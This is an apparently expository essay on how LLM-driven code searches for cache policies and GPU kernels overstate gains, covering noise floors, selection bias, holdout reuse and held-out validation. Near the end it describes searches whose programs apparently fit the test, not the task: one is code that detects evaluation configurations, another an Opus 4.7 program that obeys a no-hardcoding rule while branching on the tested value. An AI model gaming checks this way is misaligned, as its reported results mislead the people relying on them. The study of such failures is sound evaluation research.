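The textbook meaning of a 95% interval depends on random sampling. If researchers drew workloads at random from some population many times over, about 95% of the intervals would contain the population's true average. The ArchAgent team took its 19 workloads from one benchmark suite, SPEC, and kept only those that put pressure on the cache, so they are not a random sample.

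The average gain for those 19 slices on that simulated machine is 0.93%, and no interval is needed. The interval matters for the broader claim that Policy31 is faster on similar programs. It estimates how much the average might change if other such programs replaced these 19, on the generous assumption that the 19 are a fair sample of some larger group.

The interval is therefore more useful for casting doubt on a claim than for confirming it. If it includes zero, the sign of the result may depend on which programs the researchers chose, even under the generous assumption. If it excludes zero, the gain is fairly consistent across the chosen workloads, but other kinds of programs could still behave differently. The interval also doesn't correct for the search having picked its winner by its score on these same workloads, which tends to raise the average without widening the spread.

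### When the score changes on every run

A search that trains neural networks or times code on real hardware gets a different score each time it runs the same program, so it needs a rule for deciding when a better score means a better program. *AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes such a rule for a team of AI agents that try to improve a shared current best program. In one task, each candidate program trains a small language model for five minutes. The score is the model's prediction error in bits per byte of text, so lower is better.

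The rule uses σ, the standard deviation of the score when the same code runs with different random seeds:

- If the candidate beats the incumbent by more than 2σ, the search accepts it.
- If it wins by 2σ or less, the search runs it again with a second seed and accepts it only if both runs beat the incumbent.
- If it doesn't win, the search rejects it.

Gao and colleagues wanted to prevent what they call "champion pollution". If the search accepts a candidate because of a lucky score, that distorts all later comparisons, because every later candidate builds on the accepted one and has to beat its score.

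The search estimates σ from the second runs that the rule already requires, so it spends no extra experiments on calibration. Each rerun gives a pair of scores, $\ell_{1}$ and $\ell_{2}$, for identical code. From *n* such pairs,

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ell_{1,i}-\ell_{2,i}\right)^2}$$

The formula includes the 2 because the difference between two independent scores has twice the variance of one score. Using pairs also keeps real differences between programs out of the estimate. The search uses a cautious default until it has three pairs, then switches to the formula. It fixes the estimate once it has five pairs so that later data can't change the status of earlier decisions.

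With only five pairs, the true σ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate if the noise follows a normal distribution. A threshold set at twice the estimate could therefore be as low as 0.8 or as high as 3.2 times the true σ.

The rule is also better at keeping out harmful changes than useless ones. Suppose the incumbent's recorded score equals its true average and the noise is normal. A candidate one σ worse than the incumbent would be accepted about 3% of the time, compared with 16% if the search accepted any higher score. A candidate exactly as good as the incumbent would be accepted about 26% of the time: 2% by winning outright and 24% by winning narrowly twice. Accepting an equally good program doesn't hurt performance, but it adds a false improvement to the record.

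A search's total gain can be real even if many of its accepted steps are noise. In one of the team's runs on the language-model task, the search accepted seven improvements out of 93 experiments and lowered the error from 0.9777 to 0.9730. In separate tests with repeated seeds, the team estimated σ at about 0.0007. The total gain of 0.0047 is nearly seven times σ, so noise in the first and last scores is unlikely to explain it. But the average gain per accepted step is only about one σ, so many of the individual steps could be noise. One of the seven was a "noise-floor recalibration" of the starting program, which seems to have been a new measurement rather than a new idea.

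### Checking the winner with fresh seeds

Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, use a language model to adjust the training of programs that steer a spacecraft. They keep the search fast by leaving the strict test until the end. To measure the noise, they run a fixed baseline with several random seeds and take the standard deviation σ of its scores. After the search, they rerun the top few candidates with seeds the search never used and report the mean of these runs instead of the original best score. They accept a gain only if that mean beats the baseline's mean by at least 2σ and every run meets the safety requirements. In a rendezvous task, the winner beat the baseline by about 15σ.

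Results from fresh seeds are clearly better evidence than a winner's original score, which was probably lucky. The 2σ threshold is less suitable for small gains, because σ is the noise in a single run. With five runs of each program, the standard error of the difference between the two means is only about 0.63σ, so a gain of 2σ is more than three standard errors. A real gain of 1σ would fail this test however many runs confirmed it. For a claimed gain of one percent in a noisy system, it makes more sense to compare the gain with its standard error and add runs until the confidence interval is narrow enough.

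Alameldeen and Wood give a formula for the number of runs. If *c* is the standard deviation as a fraction of the mean, and *r* is the largest acceptable relative error in each design's average, then for 95% confidence

$$n \approx \left(\frac{2c}{r}\right)^2$$

They advise setting *r* below half the expected gain, so that the intervals for the two designs don't overlap. For a gain of 1%, *r* can be at most 0.5%. Their database workload had a *c* of 3.27% in runs of 200 transactions and 0.98% in runs of 1,000. The formula gives about 171 short runs or 16 long ones for each design, so the long runs use less than half as many transactions in total. The formula treats the two designs separately, and a paired comparison would often need fewer runs.

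Neither team's rule works unchanged in ChampSim. Rerunning a policy there gives a σ of zero, so any positive difference would pass. To estimate a noise floor, researchers have to introduce variation. They could change the page assignments or shift the starting point of each slice, run both policies under each condition, and take the standard deviation of the log ratio.

Researchers could also make edits to the seed program that should not affect performance, such as changing a constant in the function that assigns instructions to table entries. If a dozen such variants of Mockingjay differed by 0.3%, a candidate's 0.3% lead over the incumbent would not be evidence of a real gain. Researchers can run this test before the search begins, and it adds only a dozen evaluations to a search that scores thousands of candidates.

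## How much does picking the best candidate inflate the score?

The noise floor applies to a single comparison between two programs. A search scores thousands of programs and reports the one with the best score, which probably reflects luck as well as quality. The resulting overstatement, called selection bias, can be as large as the gains that processor searches report, even when each individual score is unbiased.

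### The best of 1,000 equal programs

Suppose a search proposes 1,000 candidates, all exactly as fast as the program it is trying to beat, so any measured gain is error. Suppose also that the errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. Any one candidate has a 0.13% chance of appearing more than 0.9 points faster, because that would take an error of more than three standard deviations. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 does so is about 74%.

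The expected highest score is the standard deviation of the error multiplied by a number $\kappa_N$, which is the average highest value among *N* draws from a standard normal distribution:

| Number of candidates | $\kappa_N$ | Expected best score if the error is 0.3 points and no candidate is better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.00 points |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.31 points |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.53 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 points |
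| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 points |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.16 points |

A search through 1,000 equally good candidates would therefore show a gain of about 1 point on average, slightly more than Policy31's lead over Mockingjay. Doubling the error doubles this inflation, but going from 1,000 candidates to 10,000 adds only 0.2 points, so a rough count of the candidates is enough for this calculation.

ChampSim has no timing noise, but selection bias still inflates its scores. The error here is the difference between a candidate's gain on the 19 workloads and its average gain across the wider group of programs that the claim covers. Some candidates happen to suit those workloads, and a search that keeps the highest average favours them. An error of 0.3 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.3 points in the gain across the 19 workloads, which is plausible for Policy31.

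### Correlated candidates and fresh runs

Candidates in a code search are rarely independent. Most descend from the same few parents and share most of their code, so a workload that happens to suit one probably suits its relatives too. An error that all candidates share can't affect which of them wins. If the candidates' errors have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, the inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. In the example with 1,000 candidates, it falls from 0.97 points to 0.69 at a correlation of 0.5, and to 0.31 at 0.9.

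The shared error still affects the result. If the 19 workloads happen to suit the whole family of candidates better than they suit Mockingjay, every candidate's lead over Mockingjay is too large. Before the search starts, this error is as likely to be negative as positive, so it adds uncertainty but not bias. Because the finalists share this error, their scores can be close together even if their common lead is inaccurate.

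A fresh validation run removes the bias if its errors are independent of the errors in the search. In the example, the winner's expected score on a fresh run is zero, its true gain. Whether a run is fresh depends on the source of the error. New random seeds are enough if the only error is random variation in training, but a new ChampSim run on the same traces reproduces the old error exactly. ArchAgent's billion-instruction runs were partly fresh. They could correct for luck due to the short search runs, but not for luck in the choice of the 19 workloads.

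The team also has to report the fresh score whatever it is. If it validates ten finalists and reports the best fresh score, it brings back some of the bias. With independent errors of 0.3 points, that bias is 0.46 points, since $\kappa_{10}$ is 1.54.

### When some candidates really are better

Real candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model how much. In each round of their loop, a language model proposes *K* candidates, and the search compares each with the incumbent on the same test items. They write the measured gain of candidate *k* as

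$$\hat{\Delta}_k = \Delta_k + c + \eta_k$$

- $\Delta_k$ is the candidate's true gain. Across candidates it has a mean of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of *s*.
- *c* is the error that all the candidates share, because they face the same incumbent on the same items.
- $\eta_k$ is the candidate's individual error, with a standard deviation of *e*.

All three follow normal distributions and are independent of each other. The measured gains within one round then have a standard deviation of $\sigma = \sqrt{s^2 + e^2}$, and a fraction $h = s^2/\sigma^2$ of their variance reflects real differences. The best-scoring candidate's measured gain overstates its true gain by an average of

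$$(1-h)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

If the candidates are all equally good, *h* is zero and the formula reduces to the one in the first example. If the real differences are as large as the individual errors, *h* is one half. With four candidates and a standard deviation of 0.3 points for both the real differences and the errors, the highest scorer measures about 0.44 points above the group average, and half of that lead is real.

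The formula describes the best-scoring candidate whether or not the search accepts it. A search normally accepts a candidate only if it scores above the incumbent, which raises the bias when most proposals make the program worse. Suppose a candidate is worse than the incumbent by one standard deviation of the total error. Its measured gain is correct on average, but the search accepts it only if the error favors it by more than the real loss, which happens 16% of the time. In those cases the error averages 1.53 standard deviations, so the search logs an average improvement of 0.53 standard deviations when the program actually got worse by one.

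To test the model, Hu and Tang had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions for three tasks: sorting questions by the type of answer they need (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages by intent (Banking77), and school mathematics (GSM8K). They scored every proposal on both the items used for selection and 600 held-out items. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task. About half of the error variance was shared between candidates.

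In the first round, where no earlier choice has used the items, the model's predictions match the observed bias well on average. With 16 selection items, accepted changes overstated their gains by an average of 9.1 points. The model predicted 9.0, but only 6.0 if it ignored the acceptance step. Hu and Tang took the spread of true gains from separate pilot runs rather than fitting it to these results. The predictions were much less accurate in individual settings. On Banking77, the model predicted 7.0 points and the observed figure was 12.9, based on only four accepted changes. The model can therefore give the rough size of the bias, but it is too imprecise to correct a particular result.

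### Sixteen items against 256

Hu and Tang then ran a larger study with the design and hypotheses fixed in advance. Each run lasted 20 rounds, with four proposed rewrites per round, and used the same selection items throughout. The search used greedy acceptance, keeping the best rewrite whenever it scored higher than the current program. The table shows averages over eight runs, in percentage points. The "excess" is the final program's selection score minus its accuracy on the 600 held-out items.

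| Task and model size | Held-out gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items | Excess, 16 items | Excess, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5 billion parameters | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| TREC, 7 billion | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| Banking77, 1.5 billion | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

With 16 items, the final selection score was 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy. With 256 items, it was 1 to 5 points above. In the Banking77 runs with 16 items, the search log showed the selection score rising by 12.5 points, while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

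Random error falls with the square root of the number of items, so 16 times as many items should cut it by a factor of 4. The excess fell by a factor of 4 to 13, probably because the overstatement, which equals $e^2/\sigma$ multiplied by $\kappa_K$ in the model, does not always shrink at the same rate as the error. It shrinks in proportion to $e$ when error dominates, and in proportion to $e^2$, which would be a factor of 16, when real differences dominate. More items therefore help both by making each score more accurate and by making the winner more likely to be a better program.

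However, more items clearly raised the held-out gain only on TREC. There was little improvement to find on the other two tasks.

A search that starts from a strong program is closer to ArchAgent's situation. Hu and Tang reran their loop with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, starting from an already competent instruction. Over eight runs with 16 items, the reported gains averaged 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the held-out changes were −1.5 and +0.2 points. Almost the entire reported gain was selection bias, because there was little real improvement left to find.

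They found the same problem in GEPA, a published prompt optimiser. It keeps a pool of candidates rather than a single incumbent, which makes it more like AlphaEvolve. Starting from a strong program with 16 items, GEPA's selection scores showed gains of 25 points on both tasks, but the held-out gains were 1.6 and 4.1. GEPA's overstatement, where it was large, was 1.1 to 1.9 times the model's prediction. One reason is that the candidates in the pool had already passed a selection on the same items. (GEPA's published results use separate test sets, so this doesn't cast doubt on them.)

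### Reusing the same evaluation set

In most searches, including ArchAgent's, every round uses the same evaluation set. This changes the bias in two opposing ways.

First, an incumbent with a lucky score makes it harder for later candidates to win by luck. If the incumbent's score is 5 points too high, a new candidate has to be at least 5 points better to replace it, or share some of that luck. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. With 16 items, changes that the search accepted after the first one overstated their gains by 5.2 points on average, compared with 9.7 in the model, which assumes fresh items every round. The total excess relative to the starting instruction kept growing, but more slowly, averaging 7.6 points in rounds 1 to 3, 11.8 in rounds 4 to 10, and 13.6 in rounds 11 to 20.

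Drawing new items every round may not improve the search. In a small test on TREC, with three runs per method, the search that drew new items accepted twice as many changes as the one that reused the same set, but its held-out gain was smaller (14.4 points versus 21.3). Each new draw gave weak candidates another chance to score well by luck. Three runs are too few to establish this, but they are a reason to save unused items for the final measurement.

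The other effect is that repeated scoring reveals information about the evaluation set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain why this is a problem in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. A held-out set gives an unbiased estimate for a program chosen without using it. If a researcher fixes *k* programs in advance, the largest error among their scores grows only with the square root of the logarithm of *k*. But if each new program depends on earlier scores, the later programs are no longer independent of the evaluation items, and neither property is guaranteed.

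Their remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, reveals as little as possible about the held-out set. The researcher works on a separate training set. If a program's training and held-out scores are close, the algorithm reports only that they agree. It returns the held-out score, with random noise added, only when the two differ. The researcher can then make a very large number of checks, provided that few of them reveal overfitting.

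*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) considers the same problem in machine-learning contests with public leaderboards. Under ordinary scoring, the worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of submissions. Blum and Hardt's method releases a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin, which stops contestants from exploiting small random differences. The worst-case error then grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions. But Blum and Hardt found little overfitting under ordinary scoring in the submissions to a real Kaggle contest, apparently because the contestants weren't systematically exploiting the scores, which the worst case requires.

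Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, applies this theory to code search. Suppose the feedback from the evaluator contains *k* bits in total. There are then at most $2^k$ possible sequences of feedback, so the search could have led to only a limited number of programs. Allowing for all of them gives a bound on the inflation. With *N* evaluation instances drawn at random and a confidence level of $1-\beta$, a program's measured score exceeds its true average by at most

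$$r = B\sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

where *B* is the range of possible scores on one instance. Possible inflation therefore grows with the square root of the number of feedback bits divided by the number of instances.

The bound is far too loose to certify the result of a typical search. Gallego gives an example with three test configurations and ten rounds, in which the evaluator returns only whether each candidate beat the incumbent. At 95% confidence, the bound is 1.33 times the whole range of scores, so it rules nothing out. Reducing it to a tenth of the range would take about 530 configurations. With 19 workloads and 1,000 candidates, and one bit of feedback per candidate, the bound is 4.3 times the range. ArchAgent's evaluator gave more than one bit per candidate, because the prompts included earlier programs with their scores.

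A loose bound doesn't show that the inflation is large, but Gallego also proves that no general guarantee can be much tighter, by constructing a search whose inflation grows at the same rate as the bound. The search needs programs that can detect which type of instance they are running on. For each pair of types, it tries a program that is faster on one and slower on the other by the same amount. The evaluation result shows which type is more common in the evaluation set. The search then combines these results into a program that favours the more common type in every pair. This program scores higher on the evaluation set, although its true average stays the same.

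A cache policy could in principle do this, because it has access to the addresses of the instructions that load data, and those addresses differ between programs. Gallego did find GPU programs that checked for the exact configurations used in the search.

### Do stricter acceptance rules help?

A natural response is to demand stronger evidence before accepting a change. Hu and Tang tested three stricter rules over whole runs. All of them consider the best-looking candidate in each round and differ in when they accept it:

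- **McNemar's test** counts the items on which exactly one of the two programs is right. The search accepts the candidate only if it wins significantly more than half of them, in this case at the 5% level.
- **Select-then-confirm** picks the best candidate on one half of the items and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half.
- **The Bayes gate** estimates each candidate's true gain from its measured gain and from the typical quality of proposals in a pilot study. The search accepts the best one if both its estimated and measured gains are positive.

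When the errors are independent, the Bayes rule behind this gate accepts a candidate if its measured gain exceeds $-\mu e^2/s^2$. For example, if the average proposal loses 0.3 points ($\mu = -0.3$), true gains have a standard deviation of 0.2 points ($s = 0.2$), and the error is 0.3 points ($e = 0.3$), a candidate has to score about 0.7 points above the incumbent. Greedy acceptance uses a threshold of zero, which is right only if the average proposal does no harm.

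The table combines the four settings of the pre-registered study, with eight runs of each rule per setting and 16 selection items. A change counts as harmful if it lowered held-out accuracy.

| Rule | Changes accepted in 32 runs | Harmful changes among them | Average held-out gain compared with greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 69 | 19 | – |
| McNemar's test | 3 | 0 | −5.1 points |
| Select-then-confirm | 31 | 5 | −1.6 points |
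| Bayes gate | 50 | 15 | −2.1 points |

None of the stricter rules beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. McNemar's test accepted no harmful changes but also rejected nearly all the useful ones, which lowered the score on TREC by 7 points with the smaller model and 12 with the larger one. Chance could explain the average differences between the other two rules and greedy acceptance. For the Bayes gate, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 3.2 points, so it could have missed a smaller one.

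*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) reaches a much more favourable conclusion about strict rules. Its test starts with a stake of 1 and bets half of the current stake on the candidate for each item where either the candidate or the incumbent is right, but not both. A win for the candidate multiplies the stake by 1.5, and a loss halves it. The search accepts the candidate if the stake reaches 20. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are fair at best, and the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The search can therefore stop testing as soon as the evidence is strong enough, without weakening this guarantee.

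In one experiment, small Qwen models answered with some randomness and no large improvement was available. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run on average, and 72 to 100% of these changes brought no improvement on a separate set of 120 problems. PACE accepted fewer than one change per run. In another experiment, ZayxShawn planted one large improvement among the proposals. PACE accepted only that one, while 30 to 42% of the changes under greedy acceptance were false.

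The two papers' results conflict less than they first appear to. When no improvement is available, the best rule is to reject every change, and a strict test rejects nearly all of them. On TREC, large improvements were available, so rejecting useful changes gave up a lot. PACE also counts a change as false if it makes no difference, so a high false rate need not mean much damage. Greedy acceptance lowered the smallest model's score by 4.9 points, but the largest model lost nothing even though every accepted change was false. Hu and Tang saw a similar loss on Banking77 in their exploratory runs, but it did not recur in the pre-registered ones.

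Lock-in may account for some of the remaining difference. Hu and Tang scored each instruction once and kept the score, so a lucky incumbent stayed hard to beat. In ZayxShawn's experiment, the models' answers varied randomly, so an incumbent's good luck probably didn't last. This would help explain why greedy acceptance made only about two changes per run in Hu and Tang's study and well over ten in ZayxShawn's.

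Hu and Tang tested the published form of PACE only on single decisions with fresh items, not over whole runs. With 16 items, all the strict rules did better than greedy: the average greedy decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points, while the average PACE decision raised it by 0.02 and the average Bayes-gate decision by 0.28. PACE accepted very few candidates because it needs at least eight more wins than losses, which is rare with 16 items. With 128 items, greedy gained slightly more per decision than PACE, 0.50 points against 0.43. A related betting test ran over whole searches, but with only three runs per setting. With 64 items, it ended slightly behind greedy on TREC and ahead of it on Banking77.

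PACE's guarantee also applies to each candidate separately, so a search that tests 1,000 useless candidates could still accept as many as 50. Reusing the items, or choosing the best of several candidates before the test, weakens the guarantee further.

For processor searches, the main drawback of strict rules is that they tend to miss small gains. When ZayxShawn reduced the planted improvement to 18 points, PACE captured 14 of them on average and greedy acceptance captured all 18. Improvements in a cache policy are a small fraction of that size. A search that reaches a 1% gain through many tiny steps could stall completely if each step had to pass a strict test. It is probably better to let the search explore freely and apply the strict test only to the final program.

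### What fresh items do for the reported gain

Scoring on fresh items reliably corrects the gain that a search reports, whether or not a stricter rule improves the search itself. Hu and Tang compared several ways of estimating the final gain in 151 runs with 16 selection items. The search's own estimate was too high by 10.8 points on average, and its typical (root-mean-square) error was 15.5 points. They then used 64 items that the search had never used to score only the starting instruction and the incumbent after 19 rounds. This took 128 extra evaluations, a tenth of the search's budget. The average bias disappeared and the typical error fell to 5.7 points.

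An error of 5.7 points is still nearly as large as the average true gain in those runs, 6.2 points. Fresh items remove the bias, but the estimate can still be imprecise. Hu and Tang calculate that confirming a gain of a few points would take a few hundred items.

They also tried a correction without fresh items, shrinking each accepted gain by an estimate of *h* from the search's own logs. This removed most of the average bias, but in individual settings the result was still up to 8.5 points too low or 5.8 points too high. The logs can be used to estimate how much candidates differ from one another, but not to detect an error they all share.

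*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate reporting method called SIREN. When the search ends, the researchers freeze a shortlist of candidates and take a separate pool of test items. They randomly split the pool in half ten times, each time using one half to weight the candidates by their scores and the other half to measure the weighted result. They report the average of the ten results. A bootstrap, which randomly reweights the items many times, gives an interval that allows for the uncertainty in the selection.

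On mathematics and law questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, picking the shortlist's best candidate and reporting its score on the same items gave figures 1.0 to 3.1 points above SIREN's reference value. Selection bias explains only part of this gap. SIREN gives a candidate with 35% accuracy only about 5% more weight than one with 30%, so its reference value is close to the shortlist's average, which the best candidate should beat even without luck. A fairer comparison is with a method that picks the single best candidate on half the items and scores it on the other half. The same-data figures were 0.7 to 0.9 points above that method's results, and part of this smaller difference arises because picking on half the items is less reliable.

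Many studies still omit checks of this kind. Hu and Tang cite a 2026 audit in which L. Arce reviewed 41 papers on self-improving language-model agents and found that common validity controls were often missing.

### From prompts to cache policies

Hu and Tang, ZayxShawn, and Zhang and colleagues all tuned the instructions or prompts of language models. Hu and Tang state that they did not examine code tasks. Inflation in processor simulator scores is therefore inferred from a statistical model, in which a search picks the highest of many scores, each score contains some error, and the winner's error is positive on average. The figure of 13 to 20 points does not apply to simulators, because it depends on sets of 16 right-or-wrong answers and on how much the rewrites changed those answers.

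A team with ChampSim logs could estimate the inflation for its own search by comparing two typical late candidates on each workload and taking the standard deviation *d* of the log ratios. For 19 workloads, each candidate's individual error is then about $d/\sqrt{2 \times 19}$. If *d* is 0.5 points, that error is 0.08 points, and the best of 1,000 equally good candidates would appear 0.26 points better than it is. If *d* is 1 point, the inflation is 0.53 points. Real differences between the candidates would reduce these figures. But even 0.26 points is more than a quarter of Policy31's lead over Mockingjay, and Gupta and colleagues do not report the data needed to estimate *d*.

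A direct check is to measure the apparent gain when nothing has improved. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a language model twice on 200 mathematics problems without training it in between, taking one answer per problem each time. The model appeared to lose the ability to solve nine problems and gain the ability to solve six. They also found that one such comparison is not enough. A stricter way of counting newly solved problems seemed to remove all the false gains in one comparison, but over 110 comparisons they still occurred at a rate of 5.8%.

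The equivalent for a cache search would be to run the noise-floor test on a few hundred harmless edits of Mockingjay instead of a dozen, and record how far the best score exceeds the average. This probably underestimates the inflation, because real candidates change more of the program's behaviour and so have more ways to suit the 19 workloads by chance.

The team could also use the scores it already has to pick the best candidate on ten randomly chosen workloads and measure its lead on the other nine, repeating this for many random splits. If the lead is much smaller on the nine than on the ten, the final choice was partly luck. But this check can't detect all of the bias, because the search had already used all 19 workloads to choose the parents of the final candidates. To measure how much of the gain came from those earlier choices, the team would need workloads that played no part in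 the search.

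## Does the gain hold on workloads the search never saw?

Even a perfectly fair score on ArchAgent's 19 workloads can't show whether Policy31 would beat Mockingjay on a twentieth. For that, someone has to run both policies on other workloads. After a search, a team can run three tests that answer different questions:

- A longer run of the same workloads shows whether a policy that did well over 100 million instructions still does well over a billion.
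- New workloads of the same kind, such as other memory-intensive SPEC programs, show whether the policy has become fitted to the particular programs in the search.
- Workloads of a different kind, such as data-centre programs for a policy evolved on SPEC, show how far the gain extends beyond what the search aimed at.

The only direct way to measure overfitting is to test on new workloads of the same kind as those used in the search. A policy evolved on SPEC may fail on data-centre programs without being overfitted, if nobody claimed it would work there.

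### What ArchAgent tested

Gupta and colleagues list the workloads and run lengths for each of their four policies:

| Policy | Workloads in the search | Instructions per workload in the search | Workloads in the validation | Instructions per workload in the validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy31 | 19 from SPEC 2006 | up to 100 million | the same 19 | 1 billion |
| Policy31-Tuned | the same 19, one at a time | 1 billion | the same 19 | 1 billion |
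| Policy61 | 11 Google traces | 50 million | the same 11 | 75 million |
| Policy62 | 11 Google traces | 20 million | the same 11 | 75 million |

So Policy31 passed the longer-run test, but the team reports no result for it on a workload outside the search.

Gupta and colleagues kept the search runs short partly to prevent overfitting, which probably helped a little. If each short run is the beginning of the long one, 90% of the instructions in the validation were not in the search runs. But the new instructions come from the same program, which often repeats the same loops over the same data.

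Fitting a policy to particular programs can produce a gain larger than Policy31's entire lead over Mockingjay. Policy31-Tuned, which has 13 constants tuned for each workload, is 1.5% faster on average than Policy31. The search for Policy31 also chose those constants, as a compromise across the 19 workloads, so some of Policy31's lead may come from constants that happen to suit those workloads.

Policy31-Tuned is meant to fit its workload. Gupta and colleagues propose that engineers could tune a chip this way for one important program after the chip is built. But the program's next run will have different data, so a fair test would tune the constants on one input and measure the speed on another.

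The team could have kept some SPEC workloads out of the search, but a small held-out set can't confirm a small gain. With seven held-out workloads, the 95% interval for a 0.9% gain excludes zero only if the log ratios have a standard deviation below about 1.0 point. With three, the limit is 0.4 points. The team could still run Policy31 and Mockingjay on memory-intensive programs from outside the 19, which needs no new search. Other slices of the same 19 programs, or runs with different inputs, would be a weaker test because the programs' code stays the same.

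### Agentic Architect's held-out traces

Kypriotis and colleagues did hold traces back. They had 11 SPEC traces, used five of them in the search for a cache policy and three in the search for a prefetcher, and compared the final designs' speedups on the two groups:

| Component | Baseline | Speedup on traces in the search | Speedup on held-out traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache replacement | LRU | 1.13 | 1.004 |
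| Branch prediction | the seed program | 1.023 | 1.001 |
| Prefetching | no prefetching | 1.74 | 1.77 |

(The baseline for branch prediction is an inference. Over all 11 traces, the evolved predictor is 1.100 times as fast as a simple one called Bimodal. Figures of 1.023 and 1.001 can't average 1.100, but they fit a comparison with the seed.)

The evolved cache policy beat LRU by 13% on the traces used in the search and by 0.4% on the six held-out traces. This gap may exaggerate any overfitting, because the two groups differ in how much any policy can gain over LRU. The policy's largest speedups were 1.49 on xalancbmk and 1.12 on mcf. Xalancbmk must have been in the search, because a 49% gain on one of the six held-out traces would raise their average by almost 7% on its own. If a program's data fits in the cache, or its speed depends on something other than memory, every policy performs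 about as well as LRU. On such traces, 0.4% could be most of the available gain.

To find out whether the improvement carried over, readers need the seed program's speed on the same held-out traces. Over all 11 traces, the evolved policy is 0.6% faster than Mockingjay. That figure is compatible with very different outcomes on the six held-out traces:

| If Mockingjay's speedup over LRU on the held-out traces is | then the evolved policy's gain over Mockingjay there is | and its gain over Mockingjay on the traces in the search is about |
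|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 1.004 | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| 1.010 | −0.6% | 2.0% |

If Mockingjay, the seed for the evolved policy, only matches LRU on the held-out traces, half the gain carries over, but if Mockingjay beats LRU by 1% there, the evolved policy is slower than Mockingjay. Kypriotis and colleagues ran Mockingjay on all 11 traces, so they have the data to determine how much of the gain carries over, if any.

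If the seed and the evolved policy are equally fast on the held-out traces, those traces may leave no room for improvement. This can be checked by running Belady's ideal rule on them or by starting a separate search on them. If even a search aimed directly at those traces finds nothing better than Mockingjay, the lack of a gain there is little evidence against the first search. After the separate search, however, the traces are no longer held out.

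The prefetcher's result is more convincing, although its higher held-out figure doesn't prove that its gain over the seed was as large there, because the held-out traces may benefit more from any prefetcher. Over all 11 traces, the evolved design reaches 1.76 and its seed 1.59. If this whole advantage came from the three search traces, the evolved design would have to be 45% faster than the seed on those three, which seems unlikely. Kypriotis and colleagues attribute the good transfer to the variety of the three traces, which cover regular strides, chains of pointers and long streams of data.

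A higher search score can go with a worse policy. Given the same seed, model and traces, the search program AdaEvolve reached higher scores during the search than OpenEvolve did. But its cache policy reached only 1.048 relative to LRU on the 11 traces, compared with 1.062 for OpenEvolve's policy and 1.056 for Mockingjay. Overfitting may not be the only cause, since the search score also penalised cache misses.

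The choice of traces for the search mattered too. When the team replaced gcc with xalancbmk in the search, performance over the full set fell by 4%. Xalancbmk's speed varies by 54% between policies, so it dominated the score. (This result is hard to square with the 1.004, which implies that the search for the best policy did include xalancbmk. The two results may come from different sets of traces.)

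### Sixteen GPU programs that lost their speedup

The most detailed study of what goes wrong on held-out tests concerns GPU code. In August 2026, Gallego reported 65 searches on 22 tasks, 12 from cryptography and 10 from scientific computing. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each ran one search per task, lasting 10 to 15 rounds. In each round the model wrote one program, which replaced the current best if it scored higher on a fixed set of configurations, usually three.

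A configuration is a choice of input size, settings and type of data, so it corresponds to a workload in a processor search. Gallego held one configuration out of the search and used it once, to test the final program. Nobody asked the models to exploit the test, and the instructions required programs to work for any settings.

In 53 of the 65 searches, the final program was at least 5% faster than the seed on the configurations used in the search. On the held-out configuration, 37 of those 53 were also at least 5% faster. Of the other 16, ten were slower than the seed, two gave wrong answers, and four ran at about the same speed. The failure rate was 30%, but with only 53 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 44%.

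Gallego distinguishes four ways in which a program can fit the test rather than the task. The code below is simplified.

**A neglected branch.** Nine of the 16 programs were fast for the settings in the search and slow for others. Opus 4.7 wrote one for sumcheck, a step in a type of cryptographic proof:

```
if (d == 2) { fast_path(); }      // every configuration in the search
else        { general_path(); }   // the held-out configuration, d = 3
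```

One program ran 8.14 times as fast as the seed in the search but 0.90 times as fast on the held-out configuration. The instructions prohibited building fixed settings into the program. It complied by reading *d* while running, as required, and then branching on the value.

This kind of fitting doesn't always leave a visible condition in the code, so checking for suspicious conditions can miss it. In another task, Opus 4.7 rewrote a multiplication routine to use a small lookup table. The configurations in the search used the routine three times per thread, and the program ran 2.10 times as fast as the seed. The held-out configuration used it 15 times per thread, which used up the GPU's fast registers, and the program ran only 0.34 times as fast as the seed.

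**A wrong answer on an untested path.** Two programs failed because the search never ran the faulty part. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one of them for a task that uses arithmetic in one of two number systems:

```
if (field == GOLDILOCKS) { r = tuned_reduce(x); }
else { r = reduce(x, 0x222222222); }   // should be 0x22222221D
```

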